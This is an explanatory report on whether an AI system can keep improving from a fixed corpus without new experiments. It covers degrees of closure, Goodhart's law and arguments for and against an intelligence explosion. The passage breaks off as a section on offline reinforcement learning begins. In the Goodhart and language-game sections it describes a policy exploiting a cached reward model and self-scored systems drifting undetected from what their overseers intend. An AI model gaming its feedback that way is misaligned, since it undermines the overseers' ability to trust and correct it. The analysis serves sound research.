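# Can an AI system improve itself from a fixed corpus without new experiments?

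## What a fixed corpus is, and what counts as a new experiment

A fixed corpus is all the recorded data that an AI system may learn from, with nothing added from outside. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots and coding agents, the corpus is mostly books, web pages and source code. It can include the results of past experiments, since scientists write them up, but not the results of new ones. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether a system limited to such a corpus could keep improving, and for how long.

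*From AGI to ASI* (2026) recounts how AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, trained itself to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. It did so by playing against itself, using only the rules. Medicine looks different because nobody can settle whether a new molecule is safe by rereading old papers. Most of what people want from AI lies somewhere between chess and drug testing, and guesses differ about which it resembles more.

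Forecasters care about the answer because of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument does not establish how fast this would happen. Each round of design takes only as long as the computation if the machine needs nothing from outside its data centre, but takes much longer if it has to wait for clinical trials, customers or factories.

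### How a language model learns

Training begins with pretraining, in which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a neural network to billions or trillions of examples. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, its error on the token is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. The pretraining loss is the average of this error over unseen text, and lower is better.

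The result is a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers then refine it, partly with more prediction on selected examples and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and training rewards good ones, penalises bad ones, and adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely.

The debate often uses three terms from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing an action, or the next piece of text, in each situation; a language model's weights encode one. A reward is the score an output receives. The environment is whatever responds to the policy's choices; *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes it as what "maps agent outputs into inputs". For a coding agent, the environment is the computer that runs its program and returns a result or an error message, and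 the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails.

Training a model by prediction doesn't change the data, but in reinforcement learning, as Schaul notes, the learner's behaviour changes the data it learns from, which in turn changes its behaviour. This feedback is why the question of experiments arises. Reinforcement learning is also no longer a minor stage of training. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the later stages of training, often built on synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

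### Improving once and improving recursively

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. A model that trains on its own output and then scores higher on a test has improved, but it has not necessarily become better at improving. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this form of the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2001 and 2007 reserved the term for gains in the capacity to improve, not in task performance.

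*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) explains the difference with a robot that learns to grasp objects. A robot that practises and keeps the skill has gained a capability. If the system also revises the code that computes its reward, keeps the revision and uses it to train the next policy, it has changed how it learns. Many published "self-improving" systems only gain capabilities. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) warns that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursion.

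*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a usable test for "recursive gain". A system shows it when the successor it helps to build is better at making improvements, so that the successor can make the next advance of similar size with less work, or a bigger advance with the same resources. Suppose a model uses 1,000 hours of computation to find a change that makes training 10% more efficient. If its successor finds another 10% in 800 hours, that is recursive gain. If the successor needs 1,500 hours because the easy ideas have already been found, it is not, even if the successor beats its predecessor on every benchmark. Sunehag points out that advances could still arrive sooner in the second case, with enough extra resources. Rising scores and shorter gaps between releases are therefore not enough to show recursive gain.

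Sources define the term differently. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Schaul applies it to an improving agent whose outputs can serve as its own later inputs, as text can. A model that got better by arguing with itself would meet Schaul's definition but not Anthropic's. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* breaks the popular version into three assumptions: models can keep producing better models, each one yields a bigger gain than the last, and the loop loses no efficiency. Interconnects roughly accepts the first and rejects the other two.

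### A better model and a better learning algorithm

A trained model is the set of weights produced by training. A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into those weights, including the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting the weights. Learning algorithms transfer to new tasks much better than trained models do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess is little use at Go, while the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero can master both. Similarly, researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to process text, but it also works for images, audio and robot control.

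A system's design and its training data can improve independently. *From AGI to ASI* cites AlphaZero as a system that reached superhuman play under a fixed design by learning only from data it generated itself. Researchers can also change the design and get a stronger model from the same data.

Improvement may mean that a system can do more things now or that it could learn more quickly later, and a fixed corpus may allow one without the other. If the corpus contains nothing about how a particular factory runs, a model can't learn this from it. But researchers might conceivably use no data from the factory and still find a learning algorithm with better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs less data to acquire a skill. Such an algorithm might learn the job in a week on the factory floor, where today's algorithms would need years of recordings.

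### Five degrees of closure

A closed system is a learner and surroundings that receive no new information from the outside world, though they may compute and check things internally. How closed a system is depends on where one draws its boundary. Sunehag gives the example of a language model inside a controlling program that writes prompts for it and checks its answers. The prompts are outside help if the boundary encloses only the model, but they are the system's own work if it also encloses the program. Five degrees of closure cover the cases that people argue about, and each allows everything the previous one did.

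At degree 1, the learner trains only on the corpus, using a procedure that someone chose beforehand. It may make many complete passes, or epochs, through the text, but adding synthetic data, which is text written by a model, goes beyond degree 1. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* asks how much better it is to enlarge a small, high-quality corpus with synthetic data than to train on it for several epochs.

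Degree 2 adds text that the model writes and judges itself. The model might draft a thousand solutions to textbook exercises, grade them, and train on those it graded highest. If a verifier is anything that judges whether an output is right, the model is its own verifier here, so the verifier has the same blind spots as the writer.

Degree 3 is a mechanical checker, such as a proof checker, a program that runs code against tests, or the rules of a game. Schaul sketches a mathematical case in which a model writes proofs, the proof checker Lean tests them, and the model earns one point for each new valid proof of a statement on a list. The model may also propose and store lemmas, smaller results that help with later proofs. The system receives no observations of the world, but Lean checks each proof independently of the model.

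*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a learner used self-training to recover a hidden rule behind some data. Without outside checks, its accuracy stayed nearly flat and ended at about 0.54, although it remained consistent with its own evidence throughout. The same loop reached 0.99 when an independent verifier was added. The setting is artificial, and a verifier that can judge answers about the hidden rule also carries information about that rule, so the gain did not come from computation alone. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a review of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers down to a model's assessment of itself, and find that higher-ranked sources go with stronger demonstrated self-improvement.

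Degree 4 adds training runs. These are real experiments, because nobody knows whether a change to the learning algorithm will help until the run is done, but they test the learner rather than the outside world. Anthropic repeats one such exercise with each model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

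The comparison is less lopsided when made by cost. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) studied the NanoGPT speedrun, an effort to train a small language model ever faster, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. In its preliminary runs, AI agents were more cost-effective only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,000. Such loops use chips and time but need no new text, since, as Forethought notes, every experiment can use the same data. Timing code on a chip does measure a physical object, but that object is the system's own hardware, which degree 4 allows.

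Degree 5 is live contact with people, markets, laboratories or machines. *CARE* (2026) describes customer-service agents that learn from their work in production, where any customer may bring a complaint that no existing corpus contains. The software reviews what happened, traces errors to their sources and retrains the model automatically, but a new version must pass evaluation and deployment gates before it serves customers.

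Whether human ratings count as new experiments depends on whether people are still rating the model's answers. While they are, the system is at degree 5. Developers can also train a reward model, a network that imitates the raters, and then stop collecting ratings. The reward model is derived from recorded data, so the system is then back at degree 2. Schaul points out that such a cached copy makes the system self-contained but leaves it open to exploitation, because the policy can find outputs that the copy scores highly but the raters would not have.

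The sentence "it can improve without new experiments" therefore makes a different claim each time:

| Degree | What the learner may use | What the sentence claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The corpus alone | Recorded text holds more than training has so far taken from it |
| 2 | Also its own writing and its own verdicts | The model recognises good work often enough to learn from its own |
| 3 | Also a mechanical checker | Search plus checking yields skills that the corpus never demonstrated |
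| 4 | Also training runs | Experiments on learners yield better learners, with no news from elsewhere |
| 5 | Also live contact | Nothing, because the system is running new experiments |

Evidence for one row is weak evidence for another. AlphaZero's success doesn't show that a model can grade its own essays, because the rules of the game determined who had won. If a model stagnates on its own unchecked output, a proof checker might still help. Recent commercial progress is even harder to interpret, because frontier laboratories work at degree 5. Sunehag cites a GitHub figure of 7.38 billion commits, or recorded changes to code, in September 2026, more than five times the number a year earlier, and notes that selected repository code goes into the pretraining data of frontier models.

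The word "closed" can also be confusing. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes, regardless of where the information comes from. A robot that learns unattended in a warehouse therefore has a closed loop, even though it is at degree 5. If a team approves by hand every training run on an unchanging corpus, the loop is open, but the system is still at degree 4.

Two essays from 2026 seem far apart, but they are about different degrees. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that an isolated data centre of AI researchers would soon reach superintelligence in every domain. This data centre is cut off from customers, markets and deployment across the economy, but the automated researchers still run training experiments, so Reed's claim is about degree 4. Forethought concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion inside a data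 centre without stopping it. In its data centre, though, the AI has some real-world tasks to check itself against, human experts contribute until fairly late, and the AI learns most jobs afterwards, from data gathered in workplaces. Reed and Forethought both therefore expect live contact at some point. Forethought thinks a good enough learning algorithm would need only a few months of such data, whereas Reed thinks most of the data do not exist until AI has gone through a slow and expensive deployment.

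## The view that improvement needs live contact with the world

Reed's argument against the sealed data centre has five steps. AI systems become good at what they can practise. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. Better sample efficiency won't help, because in most cases the relevant data don't exist. Simulations and synthetic data can't replace them. The data will therefore come only from putting AI to work throughout the economy. Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research and that superintelligence is possible.

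These steps combine the claims that data are missing, that scores are missing, and that some facts do not exist yet. These claims are easy to confuse, but each rules out a different amount of progress in a closed system.

### Missing data

Reed bases the claim that skills need practice on how companies train models now. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, describes each environment as a week's work by one engineer to fix one failure seen in a frontier model. Reed reasons that if skill at coding spread to other work by itself, nobody would need to fix failures one at a time. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) similarly argues that the work companies do to teach models to use web browsers and Excel would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do.

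That is fairly weak evidence, since a company with products to sell may prefer to teach a common skill once rather than have every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel grants this for browsers but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Patel argues that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

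Reed argues that although people write a lot about their work, most of that writing describes the work without recording it. GitHub, the code-hosting site, holds a vast record of what programmers did, but nothing comparable exists for raising venture capital or negotiating with an armed group. Training a language model for such tasks is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. A model that predicts commentary lowers its loss by writing like a commentator, whether or not the moves it recommends would win. Reed says that Claude writes compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

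Better sample efficiency can't help a learner that has no examples, because even an algorithm that needs one example where today's need a thousand still needs that one. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to learn to code. On this view, AI faces the same lack of data today for most other work. Reed calls the claim about what data the companies hold partly a guess.

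"No data" is too strong a claim for many tasks, however. In the chess example, the commentary also explains the rules, and a system that has the rules can generate its own games. Descriptions can be enough when a learner can use them to build a practice environment and a way to score its results. Missing data therefore count against degree 1, where the learner has only the corpus, but they don't rule out degrees 2 to 4 unless someone shows that the system can't generate its own practice.

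### Missing scores

A closed system can write itself any number of exercises, but it also needs a way to grade its attempts. Reed imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to make its successor better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 can't enter the successor in elections and has only a test of presidential ability that somebody wrote. Improving the successor against that test risks running into Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control.

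Suppose a test score *S* is the sum of true quality *Q* and an unrelated error *E*, and both follow bell curves of equal width centered on zero. A candidate that scores *S* then has an expected quality of *S*/2. Picking the top scorer still helps, but on average half of its lead is luck. Training against the test can be worse than picking, because the system may learn an easy way to raise *E*, such as a style of answer that the test overrates. Its score can then keep rising while *Q* stays the same. Reed's title, "The Goodhart Singularity", refers to an intelligence explosion of this kind, in which an isolated system appears to approach superintelligence but has only become good at its own tests.

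Reed's main evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems that grades solutions with automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. They also accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the acceptance rate for the AI-written changes was still about 24 percentage points below the test score on average.

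Reed concludes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without more of the code being fit to merge. METR's results don't support so strong a conclusion. The tests overstated how well the models did, but the acceptance rate rose too, by perhaps 10 points a year less than the test score. That difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field at their release. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

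When scores are missing, degree 2 fails because the model's own judgments can't be trusted. Degree 3 fails for any task without a mechanical checker. Degree 4 doesn't help with such tasks either, since a training run only shows how the successor scores on the same doubtful test.

### The ceiling on human data and human judgement

People could supply the missing scores, but Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that this would also limit the model. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They think a model trained to imitate people can become competent at many things but probably won't become superhuman at many important ones, because the data doesn't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered. Similarly, if experts score a plan before anyone tries it, the model can't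 discover a strategy that experts underrate.

Their remedy is grounded reward, their term for a score that comes from the consequences of an action. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good provides human prejudgement, while someone who eats the cake and reports on it provides a grounded reward. Both signals come from people, but only the eater's report is based on how the cake turned out.

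Silver and Sutton argue from history that an agent without live contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's laws. People got beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments. But some advances also come from thinking harder about old data. Astronomers had recorded the oddity in Mercury's orbit decades before general relativity explained it, though physicists also went on to test the theory with new observations.

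Silver and Sutton do not ask for contact with the outside world in every field. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system, and in 2024 reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is degree 3 in this report's terms. They reject degree 1, and they are doubtful about degree 2 because they expect a strong agent to outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. They want degree 5 for problems messier than formal mathematics, because earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulated problems with one precise reward but never extended to open-ended ones.

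Ni's *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* (2026) applies the argument to offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from a log and can't try actions out. A policy trained this way and then frozen can't exceed what the log contains. Ni would use the log to prepare a policy for later experience, and would leave it free to try actions about which the log contains little data.

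Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies based on this idea. According to *Learning from Experience* (2026), Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

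### Facts that do not exist yet

Reed raises another objection to simulation, calling it more fundamental and more speculative. Some data arise only when people in a market respond to something. Before a product goes on sale, its customers' reactions aren't recorded anywhere, so an AI system in a data centre can't obtain them by collecting more files or doing more computation.

Reed credits the economist Friedrich Hayek, while noting that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers, for example, has to know which ones have room now. Statistics can't give a planner this knowledge, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in important details.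 A market gets round this through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Reed's isolated data centre lacks local knowledge, as the planner does, and has no prices to guide it.

Hayek's 1968 lecture *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002) went further and described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. He observed that nobody would hold a race if they knew the winner in advance. But many of Hayek's facts already exist, scattered among millions of people. Reed's claim that the data "just don't exist anywhere yet" is closer to James Buchanan's argument in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982). Buchanan argued that people form their preferences in the act of choosing, so even an all-knowing designer could not work out the result of a market beforehand.

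If Buchanan is right, degrees 1 to 4 all fail for tasks that depend on such facts, and no learning algorithm could change that. Reed doubts that a data centre of geniuses could cure Alzheimer's disease, design mosquito-sized killer drones or manage a Fortune 500 company. Buchanan's argument applies mainly to the company, because only that task depends heavily on choices that people have yet to make. The biology of Alzheimer's is the same whatever people prefer, and researchers lack ordinary experimental data about it. Hayek himself distinguished science, which looks for lasting regularities, from competition, which uncovers temporary circumstances.

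Human managers can't see customers' future choices either, so an AI system could outdo them just by predicting better from the same past data. Its main disadvantage would come after the first prediction, when the managers could learn from their sales figures and it could not.

### An explosion through deployment

Patel has described how live contact with the world could itself produce an intelligence explosion. Copies of a model would do jobs throughout the economy and learn from them as people do, but the copies could also pool what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. In one version, which Patel credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, specialised agents do the work and a central model then trains on the experience they gather. As the model improves, it is used for more work, which gives it more experience to train on.

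Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't. He also expects rival companies to copy any breakthrough, which would stop the company that made it from getting far ahead.

Patel thinks today's models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from work after release. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) compares them to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each student tries to play and then writes notes for the next, but no set of notes will let a newcomer play well at the first attempt. The example shows why experience has to change the model's weights, but not why that experience must come from real workplaces, since a good enough simulator would also give a student practice.

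Patel and Reed therefore disagree about the bottleneck. Reed thinks the data are absent, whereas Patel thinks that robotics, for instance, is mainly a problem of algorithms, because a person can learn to steer existing robot hardware with very little training. In December 2025 Patel still found it very implausible that automated researchers that couldn't learn as children do would discover the missing algorithm. But Salvaggio reports that in November 2026 Patel predicted that AIs would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead to AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

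### The exception of code and mathematics

Code and mathematics fit this view poorly, because AI has advanced quickly in both with the help of mechanical checkers. Reed admits that code is an exception and explains that a program is text, so a repository contains the work itself rather than a description of it. Formal proofs have the same property. If this explanation is right, success in coding is weak evidence about jobs that leave no such record. Reed adds that even superb coding agents were not yet employable outright as software engineers in May 2026, and that companies such as Anthropic benefit from being their own customers for code, which is a form of live contact.

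AI research is a problem for Reed's view because it is itself largely code, and training runs provide much of the feedback. Salvaggio describes a test that suggests a limit here too. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses and abandoning failed approaches, which are decisions that no mechanical checker scores. However, the test measured agents from mid-2026 and is little evidence of what later ones could learn.

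If AI masters AI research, Forethought expects it to build a learning algorithm that needs very little data from each new job. Reed doubts that researchers in a closed data centre could recognise such an algorithm, because they would lack a varied set of real problems for comparing candidates. However, they could withhold everything the corpus contains about one field, train each candidate on the rest, and measure how quickly it learned the withheld field. This test would compare learning speed without any new observations, but only in fields that people have already recorded well.

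## The view that a closed system can keep improving

People who expect a closed system to keep improving agree that a learner needs varied problems and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They think the system can produce both on its own, and that a good enough learner would need very little from outside.

### Schaul's three conditions

Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most general argument for this view. He imagines an agent inside a system with no inputs or outputs, and an outside observer who measures the agent's performance. The observer can copy the agent and test the copy, but can't pass the results back. In his mathematical example, the observer only wants to know whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when he wrote.

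The agent therefore has to learn from a stand-in for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function or a critic that somebody built into the system beforehand. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability the observer wants if three things are true:

- The feedback carries enough information to learn from, and keeps agreeing with the observer's judgement throughout training.
- The agent's experience covers everything the observer cares about.
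- The agent has enough memory and computing power.

Schaul treats a shortage of computing power as probably temporary. Feedback and coverage are harder problems, and neither can replace the other. A critic that always ranks a brilliant chess opening above a dull one won't help an agent that never tries the brilliant one.

The argument is hard to reject in this form, because a system with good feedback, broad experience and ample computing power has nearly everything it needs to learn. Reed could accept it and reply that no sealed data centre has good feedback or broad experience of running a company. The dispute is over whether a system can meet these conditions without outside help.

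Schaul asks the reader to imagine Socrates and his disciples deliberating undisturbed for millennia, without collecting observations, and to consider what knowledge they might have produced by now. Silver and Sutton's historical argument suggests they would probably have produced a great deal of mathematics and rather poor physics. Schaul also conceded in 2024 that no existing method of training language models gave good enough feedback for such a process. Prediction error on text is tied to real data, but it doesn't measure what users want. Human ratings do measure that, but a system that collects them is no longer closed.

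### Language games

Schaul proposes having the agent play language games, a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A language game is a set of rules, which could be written as code, under which one or more players exchange text and each receives a score at the end. For example, two copies of a model might bargain over goods, with each copy scored by the value of what it obtains. Playing produces new text, and the score provides the feedback. Schaul admits that the proposal is almost a tautology, since his definition covers every interactive way of generating data that comes with a usable score.

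His more substantial claim is that the agent should play many narrow games, because it is much easier to write a reliable scoring rule for one narrow game than for good thinking in general. A "meta-critic" then selects which games are worth playing, and it can judge a game after the agent has played it for a while. Suppose a debating game makes the model more persuasive but less accurate. The debate scores would not reveal this, but falling scores in a factual quiz might, and the meta-critic could then drop the debating game. Because the rules of a game are code, the agent could also write new games.

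Schaul doesn't claim that this keeps the system aligned with what the observer wants. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour, but it can't correct the feedback itself. If the built-in scores start to diverge from what the observer wants, the divergence may go undetected within the system. He notes that Athens executed Socrates for corrupting the youth, and takes this as a hint that a Socratic process may not stay aligned with what outsiders intend. An agent that writes and chooses its own games also lacks a clear score for how well it chooses them. If people built such a system, Schaul would want them to keep checking it and to intervene during training, so it would no longer be closed.

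Using many games partly reduces the Goodhart problem. If 100 games each measure the same ability with unrelated errors of similar size, averaging them cuts the typical error to a tenth. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all 100 games share. If every game about winning elections rests on the same mistaken idea of how voters decide, a model could do well at all of them and still be bad at winning real elections.

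### How much a strong reasoner could infer from little data

Another argument is that existing data contain far more than anyone has extracted from them. Yudkowsky makes it in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale, stars begin to brighten and dim, timed so that the changes reach Earth one second apart. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. They work out that the bits form a grid. After ten years of study, the two leading theories are that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed local rules. To guard against theories that only fit the noise, researchers show bright students the first 32 rows alone and test the students' models on the next 224.

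A second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. Much later, people read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens did. The aliens think so slowly that they never realise what is happening. The people in the story stand for an AI system, and the aliens for us.

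Yudkowsky accepts that data limits what anyone can infer, but thinks people fall far short of that limit. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 ideally informative bits are enough to pick one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and 40 to pick one from a trillion. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank it below Newton's theory.

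The computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that infinitely many laws fit a few frames of an apple. Probability theory shows why more thinking doesn't remove the problem. For two theories A and B,

odds of A over B after the data = odds before × P(data | A) / P(data | B).

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same fall at a webcam's precision. A rule that everything accelerates downwards also predicts it, and is simpler than either theory because it requires no enormous unseen planet. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's essay are computer renderings, made by programs that contained neither theory.

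After the first 2,000 frames, another of the same kind adds little. By titotal's figures, the gravitational pull between two small apples half a metre apart is about ten billion times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed special apparatus, including a 160 kg ball and a cage to keep out the wind, to measure the attraction between two balls.

This objection refutes the webcam example if Yudkowsky meant that the AI could learn which theory was true. It weakens the claim about a fixed corpus much less, because the written record already includes Cavendish's results and centuries of astronomy. titotal thinks an AI could derive the laws of physics from those experiments far faster than people did, but would still need the experiments. Yudkowsky's own story is consistent with this, since two theories remained after a decade of thought, until new data ruled one out.

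### Same orbits, different laws

Researchers can test whether a better learner finds more in the same data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, scoring above 0.9999 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its answers implied a different law in each of five samples, none of them Newton's, and in three of the five the force didn't depend on distance. A learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law.

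Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design. The earlier model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. On a simpler set of simulated orbits, a model given the previous 100 positions learned to represent ellipses, the shape Johannes Kepler used to describe the planets' paths, while a model given only the last two positions represented forces, as Newton did.

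The result partly supports Yudkowsky, because changing the learner revealed a law that was already implicit in the orbits. But the researchers tried a window of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. The model that fitted Kepler's ellipses also predicted later positions more accurately, so a closed system choosing by prediction error would have kept it over the model that used Newton's forces.

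### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Tom Davidson's argument in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks doesn't require the corpus to cover most jobs, because he expects the AI system to learn those later with the sample-efficient algorithm it discovers in the data centre. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. That might be too little for today's algorithms, but it is far more than a person needs to become competent.

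The argument depends on algorithms working well outside the setting they were developed in, as AlphaZero's algorithm and the transformer do. Davidson adds the example of human learning, which evolved for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory.

These examples vary in strength. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred only between games with exact rules and a clear winner. The transformer transferred to new fields, but developers had to train it on a lot of data in each one, so it doesn't show that an algorithm can learn a new field quickly. Human learning does show this, but it evolved through a very long period of contact with the real world. Reed also cites evolution in doubting that anyone could identify such an algorithm without diverse real problems.

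Forethought answers that an AI company, unlike evolution, would be deliberately looking for an algorithm that transferred. Researchers could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, test it on general computer use, the game World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government IT systems, and revise it until it worked on all of them. An algorithm that coped with such different digital tasks would probably cope with physical and social ones too, and the company could check it on a few real tasks along the way.

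Small experiments support part of this. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer search for a learning rule that used only toy environments. The resulting rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called DiscoRL, which used Atari games to discover a rule that beat earlier ones designed by people. According to a summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), this rule also worked on unfamiliar games such as NetHack, and training on a more varied set of environments produced a stronger rule. That result fits Reed's point about the value of diverse problems, although all of these environments could run inside a data centre.

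In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tested whether people need to design the problems. He used DiscoRL's method but replaced its games with sixteen made from random neural networks, which determined what each action did and most of its score. After training a learning rule on these games, he froze it and used it to teach new agents six games that people had designed. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all six, so practice on machine-made problems improved a learning algorithm. However, the trained rule lost to DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015, on all six. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, agents averaged −185 points with the untrained rule, 47 with the trained one and 188 with DQN.

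On four new games from the same generator, however, Gaspard's rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. If a system had tested the rule only on games it generated itself, the rule would have appeared nearly as good as DQN. The human-designed games revealed the weakness, much as Reed would predict. But a closed system could store such games in its corpus and use them as tests. Gaspard also made only one training run, on a small budget, so nobody knows how good such a rule could become.

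Forethought concedes another difficulty, which it calls a paradigm tax. Current models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and pieces of code. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a handful of its own papers won't be enough to train its successors. The system would have to write many varied examples, or find a way for its successors to learn from fewer. Davidson expects data problems to slow a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips. He would be surprised, though, if these problems more than doubled the explosion's length.

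### Where the two views part

Reed and Schaul could agree on what a learner needs and still expect opposite results. Four questions divide the two views:

- What can fixed data support? A corpus is most informative about actions like those it records, and a better policy will often act differently. Reed thinks that for most work the corpus holds little beyond commentary. Yudkowsky thinks that even small amounts of data hold far more than people have inferred from them.
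- Does computation add anything? Thinking for longer produces no new observations, but it can draw conclusions that nobody has drawn before. It is less clear when a model that trains on its own conclusions becomes more capable, and when it only becomes more confident in its mistakes.
- Where does the feedback come from? Schaul would build it into games and have a meta-critic choose among them. Reed thinks that for most valuable work only voters, customers and other people outside can supply it. They disagree least about fields with mechanical checkers.
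- How much improvement remains once the data stop growing? Forethought argues that software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so it needn't end when the supply of data does. But it also finds it quite plausible that much of the measured progress came from better data, as Reed believes. The larger that share is, the less past progress says about what a closed system could achieve.

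## Why learning from a fixed log goes wrong

Research on offline reinforcement learning bears directly on what a system can learn from fixed data, because it compares learners that have only a log with learners that can act. A log is a record of situations, actions and outcomes produced by some earlier policy, such as a hospital's treatment records or a game-playing program's stored games.

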